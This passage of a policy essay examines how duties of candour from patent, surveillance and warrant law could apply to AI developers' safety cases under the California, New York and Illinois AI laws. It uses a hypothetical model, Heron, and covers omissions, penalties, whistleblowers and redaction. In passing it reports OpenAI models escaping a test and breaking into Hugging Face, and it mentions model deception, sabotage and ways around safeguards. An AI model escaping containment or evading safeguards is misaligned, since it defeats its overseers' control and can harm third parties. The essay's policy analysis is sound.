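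In the case itself, Abbott, which owned a patent on blood-sugar test strips, had told the US patent office that an earlier patent required a protective membrane. It had told the European office that the same earlier patent made the membrane optional, and it never gave the US office its European submissions. The contradiction came out because Becton Dickinson was fighting an infringement claim and had a reason to look. When the trial judge applied the stricter test in 2012, he again found Abbott's patent unenforceable.

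A duty of candour for AI developers could produce the same flood. Heron's developer might hand over records of 3,000 experiments, with the volunteer trial somewhere among them, and truthfully say it had disclosed everything. A regulator could ask for the full list and a short statement of the strongest evidence against each critical claim. Outsiders who send earlier publications to the US Patent Office during an examination must briefly explain why each is relevant. Applicants usually don't have to, though since January 2025 the office has charged them extra for citing more than 50 items.

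### Swearing that nothing is missing

In March 2020 the surveillance court imposed a broader duty on the FBI. The agent and the Justice Department lawyer must attest that, to the best of their knowledge, the application includes all information that "might reasonably call into question the accuracy of the information" in it. The attestation also covers facts that might cast doubt on the FBI's assessments, which the Woods Files don't have to document. A similar rule would require Heron's developer to disclose evidence against inferring the model's safety from its score, as well as evidence that the score was wrong.

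Two former officials disagreed about how much a personal certification to the court would help. Mary McCord, who had run the Justice Department's National Security Division, expected agents and lawyers to take it very seriously, according to the Reiss Center on Law and Security. Andrew McCabe, a former deputy director of the FBI, thought another form would add to an overworked agent's stress without changing how she decided what to report. An agent might make hundreds of these decisions during an investigation, few of them clear-cut. McCabe wanted the lawyers to take part in them.

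McCord also explained how honest people leave things out. Suppose three of four witnesses identify a suspect and the fourth doesn't. A prosecutor may decide that the fourth had a poor view and must be mistaken, and therefore treat the evidence as immaterial. McCord would disclose it anyway. Heron's developer could similarly dismiss the volunteer trial as small and badly run. McCord's broad standard would catch this omission, whereas the *Therasense* test would leave a lot of room to argue about it. But a broad standard also encourages the flood of documents that the judges in *Therasense* wanted to stop, so a full list needs a short summary.

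### Proving a falsehood without the file

A duty of candour needs someone who can discover that the applicant broke it. In *Franks v. Delaware*, the Supreme Court let defendants challenge search warrants but set demanding conditions for a hearing. A defendant must identify the false statements, offer proof, and make a substantial showing that the officer lied or was reckless. The false statements must also have been necessary to justify the search. If the defendant proves the falsehood at the hearing, the judge removes the false statements and decides whether the rest would still have justified the warrant. If not, the prosecution loses the evidence from the search. Lower courts usually treat serious omissions similarly, adding the missing fact and asking whether the warrant would still have been justified.

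A defendant can usually read the officer's statement before challenging it. A defendant prosecuted with evidence from a FISA order may know that the order exists but can't see the application. A judge may show it to the defence only if she needs to in order to decide whether the surveillance was lawful, and according to Goitein, courts have consistently found that they don't need to. In 2014 a Chicago judge ordered disclosure to the security-cleared lawyers of Adel Daoud, a terrorism suspect, but an appeals court reversed her. One of the appeal judges, Ilana Rovner, agreed with the result but acknowledged that a defendant who hasn't seen the application can hardly show what is false in it.

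Critics of an AI developer would face the same problem. Someone who suspected that Heron had really solved 16 problems would need the test log to prove it, and could get the log only if an official or a court demanded it.

### Do the AI laws reach omissions?

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), forbids developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. It also forbids large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The Act exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contain nearly identical bans.

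None of these bans mentions omissions, although New York's originally did. The version in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) banned knowingly making "false or materially misleading statements or omissions" in the required documents. The amended law, which Governor Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), dropped "or omissions". It also dropped "knowingly", so a developer can now break the law through an unreasonable mistake, even without meaning to deceive.

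A ban on misleading statements still covers some omissions. If Heron's developer publicly claimed that its model gives novices no dangerous help, while knowing that volunteers with Heron had done noticeably better, the claim would probably be misleading. If it published only the score of 6 out of 50, the case would be harder. US securities law has a similar boundary. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can sue over an omission under the main anti-fraud rule only if the omission makes something the company said misleading.

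The duty to publish might fill part of this gap. In all three states, a large developer's transparency report must summarise the catastrophic-risk assessments it carried out under its framework and their results. Leaving out the volunteer trial would break that rule if Heron's framework called for it, but probably not if the developer's staff had run it on their own initiative. A developer could therefore reduce what it has to report by promising fewer tests, although it would also have to publish the less demanding framework.

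Drafters can prohibit omissions when they want to. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would make it a violation "to omit a material fact" from a certification that some developers would file with the attorney general.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Ban mentions omissions | No | No, though the first version did | No |
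| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Whistleblower rules in the AI law | Yes | No | Yes |

California's legislators also weakened their bill before passing it, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and adding the good-faith exemption, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York's original ceilings were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Even these larger fines wouldn't have deterred much. Suppose a false score were worth $500 million to Heron's developer. Even if the developer lost that gain when caught, a $30 million fine would deter it only if officials caught at least 94% of such lies. A prosecutor might count several false statements as separate violations, but under the current ceilings it would take more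 than 160 violations for the fines to match the gain.

Only the state attorney general can sue for these penalties in New York and Illinois. Both Acts rule out private lawsuits under their provisions, so a rival or campaigner who found a false statement would have to persuade the attorney general to act.

### Protecting the people who know

Employees already know about the tests their company leaves out. California protects staff responsible for critical safety risks if they report a "specific and substantial" danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or someone in the company with authority over them or the problem. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to whoever used it.

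As Kodama and Chen explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026), a guide for lab staff, a general Californian law also protects every other employee who reasonably believes that the company has broken a law and reports it. The wording on omissions therefore matters to whistleblowers too. An engineer outside the risk team who knew about the volunteer trial would be safer reporting the omission if it were clearly illegal. Otherwise she would have to show that she reasonably believed the published report was misleading.

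Illinois copied California's special protections for whistleblowers and added a state hotline that staff can use, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that New York's Act has no such protections. But Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try* reports that most states protect only reports of legal violations and describes New York's general whistleblower law as an exception. No single federal law covers private-sector whistleblowers.

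California's legislators left a serious gap when they amended SB 53 to remove contractors from the special protections. Ann Marie Cisneros, who noticed the fraud at the largest Ketek trial site, worked for a contractor. If Heron's developer had hired an outside company to recruit and supervise the volunteers, the people who knew most about the trial might not have the special protections.

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice promise not to retaliate against people who report systemic risks to the authorities, and the AI Office has an online tool for such reports. Since August 2026, employees whose contracts come under EU law have also had enforceable protection.

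### What outsiders can find in published documents

A published safety case lets outsiders check its reasoning without anyone's permission, as the reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case did. They can also compare one document with another. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, compared OpenAI's safety framework with its report on GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk. The framework appeared to require special safeguards at that level against deception and sabotage by the model, and the group thought OpenAI hadn't put them in place.

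*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's reply that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which OpenAI believed this one could not. The company accepted that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had no definitive way to measure such independence and relied on substitute tests and its staff's judgement.

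The Midas Project spotted an apparent conflict between two public documents, but it couldn't examine the tests or the staff's judgements, so only someone with access could settle the dispute. The California attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. Still, outsiders raised the problem within about a week of the release, much sooner than an annual audit would have. They could do so because California required OpenAI to publish its framework and follow it.

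Publication rules cover only the cases their drafters foresaw. In July, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, no Californian disclosure rule applied, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Legislators had narrowed some types of reportable incident to those that caused harm. OpenAI disclosed the break-in anyway. In August it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or under test, a change that would cover its own incident. Critics suspected the company also liked the publicity for its models' abilities. Hugging Face's chief executive had already called for compulsory disclosure of such attacks.

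### Trade secrets and dangerous details

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this evidence private. A full report on Heron's virus tests might include the test problems, the answers that came closest to working, and how testers got round the safeguards. Rivals could use the testing methods, and someone planning an attack could use all of it. The state laws let developers redact such details if they describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can.

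But the developer decides what to remove, and it may claim that embarrassing facts are sensitive. Vague claims of secrecy did not persuade one court. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to halt a separate Californian law that requires AI companies to publish summaries of their training data. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* reports that xAI had argued the law would expose trade secrets, and that the judge found its claims too general. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries. The decision was preliminary, and a summary of training data is much less dangerous than a record of virus tests. Still, a regulator could reasonably ask a developer to give a specific reason for each redaction and compare its redactions with those of its competitors.

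A developer can often remove the dangerous details without hiding the argument. Heron's safety case could omit all 50 problems and still state how many there were, how many the model solved, how often the developer ran the test, and whether people took part. Readers could spot the bad inference from those facts alone, but they couldn't tell whether the score was false.

### Full copies, cleared opponents and delayed release

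Officials can be allowed to read material that is withheld from the public. New York's original Act, which Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced, would have let the attorney general see a developer's safety protocol with only the redactions that federal law required. It would also have made developers keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. Neither provision appears among the final Act's transparency rules. Illinois requires audits, but DLA Piper finds no explicit right for any state body to see the unredacted reports. The Illinois bill does exempt unredacted reports held by officials from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters expected officials to obtain some. The FRONTIER Act would go further by letting federal officials read all of a verifier's supporting material.

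A confidential copy helps only if officials have the time and expertise to read it critically. The third party who would write Buhl and colleagues' "risk case" might not have access to the developer's records. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors read the most sensitive material, but it wouldn't be the auditors' job to oppose the release. A regulator could combine the two ideas by giving someone an auditor's access and the job of arguing against the safety case.

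Other fields have worked out some of the practical details. Objectors in US nuclear cases can request sensitive documents that they need for a hearing, usually soon after the public notice, and sign a non-disclosure agreement. In some British national security cases, a "special advocate" with a security clearance sees the secret evidence and argues for a person who can't see it. Once the advocate has seen the evidence, they generally can't discuss the case with that person without permission, which makes it hard to find flaws in the evidence. An opponent of Heron's release could find flaws more easily, because she could put questions to the model herself. But she would need protection from the developer, which might otherwise refuse to hire her or anyone who worked with her again.

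Delay can make publication safer. The US Patent Office normally keeps applications secret for 18 months and then publishes them, and security researchers often give a software company time to fix a flaw before describing it publicly. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2025 that AI developers accept outsiders' reports of flaws under a similar system of coordinated disclosure. The state laws already use a limited form of delay for incidents. Individual reports stay confidential, and officials publish anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

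A regulator could apply the same idea to safety cases, publishing a redacted version at release and more of it once the developer had fixed the weaknesses or withdrawn the model. Outsiders could then check whether the original redactions had hidden anything important. The right delay would depend on the hazard. A flaw in Heron's monitoring software might be harmless within months. A trick for getting round its virus safeguards could still work on the developer's next model, and a useful laboratory method would stay dangerous for much longer.
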